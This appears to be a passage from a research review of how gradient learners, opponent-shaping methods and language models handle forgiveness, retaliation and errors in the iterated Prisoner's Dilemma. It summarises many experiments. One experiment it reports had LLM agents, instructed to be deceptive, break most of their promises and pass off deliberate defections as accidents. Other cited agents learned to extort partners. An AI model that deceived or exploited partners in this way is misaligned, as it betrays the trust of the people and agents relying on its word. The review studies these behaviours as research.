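1. At first, every learner gains by lowering both p and q, because too few partners respond to cooperation. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time.
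2. Once most partners defect, learners rarely have cooperation to return, so p hardly affects their payoffs. Among constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that still have a high p therefore stop forgiving but continue to return cooperation.
3. Soon nobody forgives, and learners differ only in p. If enough of them have a high p, the population moves towards tit for tat. If not, it moves to constant defection.
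4. Players near tit for tat then become more forgiving, until they approach the limit on generosity.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by switching the learning rates at the moment when forgiveness had disappeared. The population that had learned at different rates still became generous after its members were all given the same low rate, and the population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after its members were given different rates. The spread of p at the time of the switch had therefore largely determined the outcome.

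Their gradient formula shows why a few reciprocators can matter so much. Suppose a learner never forgives, and everyone else either plays tit for tat or always defects. The next table shows how common tit for tat must be before the learner gains by raising its p.

| Learner's own p | Share of tit-for-tat players needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |

A learner that already returns most cooperation can sustain long runs of cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, so it gains a lot from raising p even if such partners are rare. It therefore raises p first and adds to the number of reciprocators, which eventually makes raising p worthwhile for less cooperative learners too.

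### How stable the cooperation is

By step 5,800, all the learners in the varied population almost always returned cooperation, and their average q was 0.41. As the average approached one half, some very forgiving learners began to defect occasionally because it earned them more. The others became slightly less forgiving in response, and most of the exploiters returned to full reciprocity. At step 25,000, one learner still returned cooperation only 68% of the time. In a much longer simulation of a smaller sample, that learner also moved back towards generous tit for tat.

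Wolfe and Plotkin then started populations of 250 learners at generous tit for tat and shifted the strategies of a random share of them by small random amounts. The populations recovered in all 500 trials where learners had different learning rates, and in none of the 500 where the rates were equal. Slow learners again kept a high p while the others became less cooperative.

Cooperation also required a large enough benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), though populations whose learning rates varied more could cooperate at somewhat lower ratios. Populations of 1,000 learners nearly always reached the same outcome at a given setting, but populations of 10 often cooperated in some runs and defected in others.

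Random disturbances, like different learning rates, can preserve reciprocators. When Wolfe and Plotkin added them to every update, populations became generous even with equal learning rates. Isolated pairs with disturbed updates still mostly defected, as described earlier, but their disturbances were smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.001 compared with 0.01 or 0.05 in the populations, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

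Learners with equal rates cooperated in McAvoy and colleagues' population simulations but not in Wolfe and Plotkin's. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the cooperation in the earlier study to brief encounters. Random partners make learners' updates differ, which might help in the same way as random disturbances. But McAvoy and colleagues' infinite population also cooperated, even though all learners with the same rule moved in the same average direction. The two studies also used different payoffs and step sizes, and neither shows which difference matters.

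### What errors do in the population

Wolfe and Plotkin kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to a 0.1% error rate. They never varied this rate, so they also didn't test the effect of more noise.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that, with errors, only one level of forgiveness leaves a cooperative population at rest, the same limit as for a pair. With b = 2c, the intended level is close to 50% when errors are very rare, 44% at a 5% error rate and 17% at 20%. A noisier game would therefore lead to less intended forgiveness, if the population still reached cooperation.

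### Taking the other player's learning into account

Another way to avoid mutual defection is to change the update rule. A plain gradient learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learner whose update accounts for how its own strategy will affect its partner's next gradient step.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A plain learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size and ∇₁V₁ is the slope of its payoff in its own strategy. LOLA instead tries to maximise its payoff after the partner's expected step:

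V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂).

The look-ahead rate η is the step size LOLA assumes for its partner. For small steps, the update becomes

change in θ₁ = δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The added term multiplies two effects: how much a change in the partner's strategy would benefit the learner, and how the learner's strategy affects the direction in which the partner changes.

Suppose two reactive players with p = q = 0.5 play the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and no errors. Each player's payoff has a slope of −0.5 in both p and q, so plain learners become less cooperative. But if a LOLA learner raises p or lowers q, it becomes more responsive, which gives its partner a stronger reason to cooperate. To account for this, LOLA adds 4.5η to the slope in p and subtracts 4.5η from the slope in q. With η = 1, the total slopes are 4 for p and −5 for q, so LOLA moves towards tit for tat by returning more cooperation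 and forgiving less.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with memory-one strategies and payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 2c, shifted so that mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 a round, and pairs of plain learners −1.98. The researchers classified 81% of the LOLA learners' play and 21% of the plain learners' play as tit for tat. If a fifth of the plain pairs had cooperated, their average payoff would have been much higher, so the payoffs are clearer evidence of cooperation than the percentages.

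LOLA's success depends on how far it looks ahead. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) examined a related Prisoner's Dilemma with an actual learning rate of 1 and look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100. At very low look-ahead rates, the learners always defected, as plain learners do. Mutual cooperation was almost certain at a rate of about 3.

LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, because each assumes that the other is a plain learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each player expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return.

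### Would LOLA learn to forgive errors?

Foerster and colleagues didn't include flipped moves. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also describes the rule LOLA learns as tit for tat, which usually defects after a defection. Two LOLA learners would be prone to long runs of retaliation if their moves were sometimes flipped.

Training LOLA with errors might not fix this. Consider two LOLA learners at tit for tat, with b = 2, c = 1 and a 5% error rate, that adjust their probabilities directly and don't discount later rounds. The ordinary part of the slope in q is about 1.9, because forgiveness would shorten feuds, but LOLA's added term is about −64η, because a stricter player gives its partner a stronger incentive to cooperate. The learners would therefore stay strict unless η were below about 0.03.

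This calculation uses LOLA's small-step approximation at a point where the payoffs change very steeply, so it can't predict the result of a full training run. It does show that errors can give plain learners an incentive to forgive while LOLA's added term pushes against forgiveness.

### Training against a mixture of partners

LOLA achieved cooperation between two players without a population. Later work suggests that methods of this kind often need a mixture of partners too.

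In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could observe how their partners changed over several games. Against plain learners, these agents learned extortion, getting their partners to cooperate more while keeping an unfair share of the gains. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating.

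Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other failed to escape defection, but a group that also included plain learners reached cooperation. Learning-aware agents gained by influencing the plain learners, which moved the agents away from constant defection. The other learning-aware agents in the group made extortion less profitable.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same idea to explain LOLA. When LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner stays close to the actual one, which is also trying to influence its opponent. When it looks many steps ahead, the simulated partner becomes more like a plain learner and LOLA learns to extort it, so two such players do badly together.

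Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues achieved cooperation without a special update rule in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They trained recurrent neural networks that could use the whole history of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed, random memory-one strategy. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced.

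The agents learned to cooperate with one another under both a standard policy-gradient method and a new method that predicts how the game will continue. Playing against many fixed strategies taught them to identify a partner and adapt to it within a game. This adaptation made them vulnerable to extortion, and when they tried to extort each other, this again led to cooperation.

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also defected when the mixture of partners stayed the same but they were told at the start of each game whom they faced. Varied partners therefore helped only when agents had to work out from play what kind of partner they had. For the new method, removing the fixed strategies also changed the initial training data, so that test isolates the effect of the partners less cleanly.

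In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as the update rule. After each 20-round match, the network adjusted the agent's strategy based on the agent's own experience. Its training partners included copies of itself, plain learners, players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected, and, later, opponents trained to exploit it.

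Over 50 matches, two copies of the agent cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. Against a plain learner, the agent ended up cooperating only 16.4% of the time, while its partner cooperated 92.9%. Lee and colleagues also trained a version only against copies, and it reached full cooperation. But during self-play training they scored both copies by their average payoff, so the cooperation between copies is weak evidence about purely selfish learners, including whether they need varied partners.

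Researchers have also applied learning-aware training to language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several models play greedily. They then used Advantage Alignment. When an agent has recently done better than expected, this method reinforces actions that also help its partner, and when the agent has done worse, the method discourages those actions. Agents trained this way against current and earlier versions of themselves cooperated while punishing greedy players.

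Learning to influence a partner doesn't always benefit the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained to influence other learners reduced their own cooperation faster when their opponents started out more cooperative.

### Which learners trained with errors

The next table compares the main studies. "None" means that the game had no flipped moves.

| Study | Flipped moves | What the learners came to do |
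|---|---|---|
| McAvoy and colleagues | None | Returned cooperation and forgave some defections |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | 0.1%, never varied | Forgave about half of defections when learning rates differed |
| Foerster and colleagues | None | Played close to strict tit for tat |
| Meulemans and colleagues | None | Extorted plain learners and cooperated with each other |
| Piche and colleagues | None | Cooperated with each other and punished greedy players |
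| Weis and colleagues | None | Cooperated with each other and mostly defected against fixed players that didn't reciprocate |
| Lee and colleagues | None; random variation in updates during training | Cooperated with copies and exploited plain learners |

Only the first three rows clearly indicate whether the learned rule is forgiving or strict. In the others, high cooperation between trained agents doesn't show how they would respond to a single accidental defection. Many of these agents saw unexpected defections in training because their partners chose moves probabilistically. That could teach them to forgive, but also to identify and exploit unresponsive partners.

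*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* tested errors more directly, by giving a gradient learner a trembling hand against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Errors can free a learner stuck at constant defection by triggering responses it would otherwise not use, but over short periods they didn't always change the course of learning. Because the opponent never learned, the experiment doesn't show whether errors help two learners reach cooperation.

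### Whether opponents matter more than the update rule

Varied opponents explain much of the difference between isolated gradient learners and evolving populations. The best evidence comes from McAvoy and colleagues, who changed only whom the learners met and saw the average payoff rise from about 1 to 3. The similar result with trial-and-error learning also counts against the idea that gradient updates themselves prevent cooperation.

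Having many partners isn't enough to produce cooperation, though. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners with equal rates faced 2,500 different starting strategies and still ended in defection, because too little reciprocity survived the early decline. Under selection, mutation can bring reciprocators back, but a gradient population without random disturbances has no way to do this. McAvoy and colleagues note that changing partners wouldn't help if everyone started as a constant defector.

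Two LOLA learners can reach cooperation on their own, so a different update rule can compensate for a lack of partners. The update rule may also affect how long cooperation lasts. Wolfe and Plotkin contrast their stable population with imitation models in which unconditional cooperators spread and let defectors return. But agents in those models choose among a few fixed strategies, while gradient learners can make small adjustments to their forgiveness, so the difference in stability could also come from the strategies available.

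## Language models in repeated games with errors

The learners described so far begin with no knowledge of the game and develop a rule from their payoffs. A language model usually already has a rule before it plays. Developers first train it to predict text, including decades of writing about tit for tat, and then train it with rewards, mostly on other tasks. Its weights normally stay fixed during play, so its payoffs can affect its moves only through the history in its prompt.

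A model that forgives accidental defections may have read that forgiveness works under noise, without ever having lost reward in a cycle of retaliation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for this. Some of its prompts described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided the language of game theory, but the models still recognised the structure and proposed strategies from game theory.

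### Strategies that models write in advance

Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The models described each strategy in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned the description into code. The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt explained the game, the self-critique prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the real-world prompt began with a situation like the trade negotiation. Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of prompt and attitude.

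The attitudes then competed in a Moran process with 12 players, using the standard payoffs and matches of 1,000 rounds. Each player kept its attitude but drew one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random for each match. A run ended when all 12 players had the same attitude. In the noisy runs, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the results for two of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Each cell shows the percentage of runs that aggressive, cooperative and neutral players took over, in that order. The last row shows the percentages expected if all three attitudes always scored the same.

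| Model and prompt | 4 of each attitude, no errors | 4 of each, 10% errors | 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral, no errors | Same start, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 2 / 53 / 45 | 14 / 47 / 39 | 22 / 38 / 40 | 52 / 25 / 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, real-world | 24 / 47 / 30 | 40 / 28 / 32 | 65 / 19 / 16 | 77 / 9 / 14 |
| Equal scores | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 67 / 17 / 17 | 67 / 17 / 17 |

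In balanced populations, noise made aggressive takeovers more common in all twelve combinations, raising the average from 13% of runs to 29%. Takeovers also became more common in all six combinations that Willis and colleagues tested, but two of those increases were only 2 or 3 percentage points and could easily be chance with 100 runs.

Cooperative takeovers fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, the fall ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the self-critique prompt, where cooperative takeovers rose from 39% to 41%, aggressive takeovers rose from 23% to 29%, and neutral ones fell.

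Cooperative and neutral strategies play much alike, so it matters little which of them wins. Aggressive takeovers are a better measure of the damage noise does, and the models rank differently on them. Noise raised aggressive takeovers by an average of 17 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar sees a tentative sign that Claude has become more robust to noise, because cooperative takeovers fell by 6 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but finds the difference isn't statistically significant. Aggressive takeovers suggest the opposite, since they rose by 17 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

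However, noise mostly removed the disadvantage of being aggressive and rarely gave aggressive players an outright advantage. In nine of the twelve balanced populations, they still took over less than a third of the time. In populations that started with eight aggressive players, noise raised their average takeover rate from 42% to 65%, just below the 67% expected if all players scored equally. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two combinations above 67% under noise, but the published results show three (77%, 73% and 70%).

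### Where the disadvantage went

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression. When errors can flip moves, a player can't be sure that an opponent who defects after a run of cooperation meant to, and may hesitate to retaliate. If so, aggressive strategies should earn more against cooperative ones with noise than without it, which can be checked using the payoffs in their paper.

| Model and prompt | Two cooperative strategies, no errors → 10% errors | Aggressive strategy against a cooperative one, no errors → 10% errors |
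|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, direct | 3.00 → 2.62 | 2.09 → 2.17 |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 2.99 → 2.61 | 2.57 → 2.47 |
| ChatGPT-4o, real-world | 2.82 → 2.74 | 2.29 → 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 2.99 → 2.07 | 1.42 → 1.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 2.86 → 2.05 | 2.18 → 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world | 2.64 → 2.51 | 2.24 → 2.42 |

With the real-world prompt, aggressive strategies gained about 0.2 points a round and cooperative pairs lost only about 0.1, which fits the masking explanation. With the other two prompts, aggressive strategies gained almost nothing or lost points, while cooperative pairs lost between 0.4 and 0.9. In those four cases, noise helped aggressive players mainly by lowering the scores cooperative players earned with one another.

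Two strict tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round in a long noisy game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies scored lower with two of the three prompts. Willis and colleagues somewhat overestimate mutual defection when they infer from payoffs of about 2 that it occurred in roughly half of all rounds. With a 10% error rate, the two players' moves differ in at least 18% of rounds whatever they intend, so an average of 2.07 means that both defect in at most 42%.

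### How strict reciprocity could produce the result

Willis and colleagues report that the cooperative and neutral strategies broadly follow tit for tat. To show how much of the result this could explain, the next table uses a simplified model in which every aggressive player always defects and everyone else follows a single rule. It gives the probability that the defectors take over a population of 12 under the experiment's payoffs and selection process. The last row repeats the observed figures for GPT-5.4 Mini with the direct prompt. Constant defection is a reasonable approximation of its aggressive strategies, which cooperated in less than 3% of rounds without errors.

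| Rule of the other players | 4 defectors, no errors | 4 defectors, 10% errors | 8 defectors, no errors | 8 defectors, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1% | 17% | 20% | 54% |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 32% | 46% | 75% | 83% |
| Contrite tit for tat | 1% | 9% | 20% | 43% |
| Observed, GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Strict tit for tat comes within three percentage points of every observed figure. Without errors, eight tit-for-tat players initially average 2.27 points a round and four defectors average 1.00. With 10% errors, mutual retaliation cuts the tit-for-tat players' average to 1.87. The defectors' average rises to 1.52, because tit for tat sometimes cooperates with them by accident and also copies their accidental cooperation. The gap between the two averages shrinks from 1.27 points to 0.35, which weakens selection, so chance decides more of the runs.

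More generosity, such as forgiving a third of all defections, would have made things worse, because constant defectors gain so much from it. Contrition roughly halves the defectors' chances in a balanced population, because it ends many feuds while giving defectors almost nothing. The models' strategies may therefore have suffered from failing to repair accidents.

The calculation fits other models less well. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another in 41% of rounds when there were no errors, so they were far from constant defectors.

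### Did the prompts mention errors?

Neither paper says whether the prompts mentioned errors, which matters because a model can't be expected to write code for accidents it doesn't know about. There are two hints that they did. In a correction note, Zúñiga Bolívar refers to "noise-aware libraries" of strategies alongside the others, which suggests that the models wrote a separate set for noisy games. Willis and colleagues attribute Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better results in noisy games with the real-world prompt to a better understanding of accidental aggression, which would be an odd explanation if the model hadn't been told about accidents.

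If the models didn't know that moves would be flipped, they were in the same position as the people who entered Axelrod's second tournament, and the results are weak evidence of what strategies the models would write for a noisy game. If they did know, the noisy and error-free runs used different strategies, so the difference in results reflects both the flipped moves and how the models prepared for them.

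Writing the strategy in advance may also make accidental moves harder to handle. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as code for larger group dilemmas, and they note that such code fails to adapt when play enters a situation its conditions don't cover. A model that chooses each move during play can at least consider whether a surprising defection was a mistake.

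### Models that choose one move at a time

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, in games of 30 rounds. Each intended move had a 10% chance of flipping. The prompt included a warning that either player "can occasionally end up taking an unintended action", but not the error rate. Some agents received no motive beyond maximising their payoff, while others received instructions to be benevolent or deceptive. In half the games, the agents could send each other a one-sentence message every round.

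Without messages, the neutral agents were unforgiving even though the prompt included a warning about accidents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared the agents' intended moves with the strategies in Axelrod-Python. The best matches included harsher variants of tit for tat, such as Two Tits For Tat, which defects twice after each defection by the opponent. After mutual defection, the neutral agents returned to cooperation only 9% of the time. Even the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds.

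In one silent game between neutral agents, cooperation began to break down when one agent deliberately defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

Messages made the neutral agents more forgiving. The agents returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections, and their play came to resemble more forgiving strategies, including Omega tit for tat. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, exchanged messages about wanting to cooperate, and resumed cooperation in round 18. Contrition fails when players misperceive moves because their accounts of what happened differ. Messages can help by letting players compare those accounts.

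Deceptive agents also sometimes passed off a deliberate defection as an accident. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke about 1%. Of 1,261 rounds in which the deceptive agents promised to cooperate, only 25 were rounds in which they meant to keep the promise and a flipped move prevented it. A player that forgives whenever its partner claims a defection was an accident would therefore do well with neutral partners and badly with deceptive ones.

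The agents may have been harsh partly because the prompt gave them only a 70% chance of another round after each one. Under the standard payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to a tit-for-tat player only if that chance is above 67% without errors, or above about 77% with a 10% error rate. An agent that judged the error rate correctly would have had little reason to restore lasting cooperation with such a partner. Every game included errors, so the experiment measures the effect of messages but can't show whether errors, or the warning about them, made the agents more or less forgiving.

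### Mistaking tit for tat for constant defection

Models get stuck in mutual defection partly because they misjudge their opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 50 games against each of five fixed strategies, with no flipped moves. The model wrote out its reasoning before every move. At each sentence of that reasoning, the researchers measured how the model classified its opponent and how likely the model was to defect.

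Against tit for tat, the model's final conclusion about its opponent's strategy was wrong in almost half of the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly concluded that the opponent always defected, and it kept defecting. In 94.6% of the rounds where its conclusion was wrong, it had correctly identified tit for tat earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. When it correctly concluded that the opponent was playing tit for tat, it tended to cooperate.

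The mistake is partly unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat and constant defection look the same. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating once and watching the response. The Q-learner that faced an error-free Grim player had a similar problem, since it couldn't learn the results of actions it never tried. This experiment had no flips, but occasional ones might help a model escape from mutual defection, because an accidental cooperation could show which strategy the opponent is using.

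### What models do after an unprovoked defection

Most studies report how often models cooperate, which depends on their opponents. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead measured how models respond to each possible outcome of the previous round. They described the standard payoffs with neutral labels, told the model the previous outcome, and asked for its next move, repeating this 50 times for each outcome.

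The first four columns of numbers in the next table show how often each model cooperated. The last column gives the calculated long-run score per round when two copies of each rule play each other at a 5% error rate, assuming the models would give the same answers in a noisy game.

| Model | After both cooperated | After only the other player defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Score with a copy, 5% errors |
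|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 2.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 2.84 |

Four of the five models never cooperated after an unprovoked defection. Only Llama was generous, cooperating 26% of the time, which is close to the one third that Molander's formula allows. It also has the highest score of the five in the last column, just below the 2.86 of generous tit for tat.

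The other scores show that a rule without generosity can still repair errors, but not always well. Pal and colleagues classify Claude Sonnet 4's rule as Forgiver, which did well when players took turns. In the simultaneous game, an accidental defection between two copies leads to the same alternating retaliation as in tit for tat, because each copy defects right after the other exploits it. The copies earn more than tit for tat only because they return to cooperation as soon as both happen to defect in the same round. GPT-5 escapes more quickly because a copy that has defected by accident defects again about half the time, in the same round that its partner retaliates, and both then return to cooperation. GPT-4o plays Grim, so one accident usually ends cooperation for a long time.

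Claude Sonnet 4's rule won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues held among the five models' strategies. No moves flipped in those tournaments, so the result isn't evidence that the rule works well under noise. The model was less forgiving when given more history. Given the previous two rounds, it defected even after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that.

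These models answered questions about isolated rounds, and nothing in the questions suggested that a defection might be an accident, so their answers show how they treat a defection that looks deliberate. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports a similar, older finding that GPT-4 often punished opponents' minor mistakes harshly with uncooperative moves.

### How far wording changes the answer

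Llama's generosity, the only clear case among the five models, depended on the prompt. Pal and colleagues originally told the models that the interaction would last "several rounds". When they instead gave the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama switched to Grim, even when that probability was only 1%.

Adding one sentence about the goal to the prompt had larger effects. When told to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected. When told to think about fair outcomes, all five models adopted rules similar to Forgiver. The first instruction describes the goal of a self-interested player in this game. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so their cooperation doesn't seem to come from a calculation that cooperating earns more.

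The format of a prompt can matter as much as its content. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same strategic personality in different formats and had them play ten rounds without errors. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with a plain version of the personality and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The next table shows, in percentage points, the largest difference each kind of change made to cooperation between two agents.

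| What changed in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the personality | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| How the prompt presented the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the game's history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Interaction between models can magnify these differences. The change of format that reduced cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents by 75 points reduced the model's cooperation against four fixed strategies by only 27 points on average. If a description makes both players slightly more likely to defect, each also meets more defections and responds to them. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek was less sensitive to the format when it played a copy of itself.

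Prompt wording also matters when noise flips moves. Willis and colleagues report that noise lowered the payoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies by 0.92 points a round with the direct prompt, but by only 0.13 with the real-world one. The real-world strategies earned less than the direct ones without noise and 0.44 points more with it. An experimenter who had tried only one prompt could have concluded that this model handled errors very badly or quite well, depending on the prompt.

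The prompt language can also affect cooperation. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* let prompts in English, French and Hindi evolve among 50 GPT-4o agents. Cooperation survived in all three languages, but its stability varied.

Researchers try to limit such effects. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two moves blue and yellow and doesn't name the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. Choosing a prompt this way makes a finding easier to repeat, but other reasonable prompts may still produce different behaviour.

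### Reward training on the game itself

None of the experiments in this section trained a model on the payoffs of the noisy game. The Moran process changed how many players had each attitude, but the strategies stayed as the models had written them. The models that chose moves one at a time were given their past results, but their weights were not updated. So when a model in these studies retaliates after an accident or forgives it, the model has not learned that this response earns a higher payoff.

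Piche and colleagues, by contrast, trained language models on reward in social dilemmas. Their models became greedy or cooperative depending on the training method, so reward can override the disposition a model starts with. But their games had no flipped moves, so the study doesn't show whether the trained agents would forgive an accident or whether training with errors would make them more forgiving.

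A model's initial disposition could still affect what reward training produces. All five models that Pal and colleagues tested kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and four of them never forgave an unprovoked defection. Tit for tat responds the same way in both situations, and it is a good starting point for two simple gradient learners, which gain by becoming more forgiving when errors occur. A language model has also learned a great deal before it plays the game, so it need not go through the random play that leads most simple learners to defect.

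The same disposition could also make forgiveness hard to learn. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens moves that the model tries and that work. A model that never cooperated in 50 trials after an unprovoked defection may do so too rarely for training to reinforce it. Its probability of forgiving could then stay near zero for a long time, as it does for a logistic learner that starts close to strict tit for tat.

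Models are also sensitive to wording, so training that makes a model more forgiving with one description of the game might not stop it from retaliating with another. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with and without flipped moves, then compare how often each forgives a single scripted defection in prompts that neither copy saw in training.
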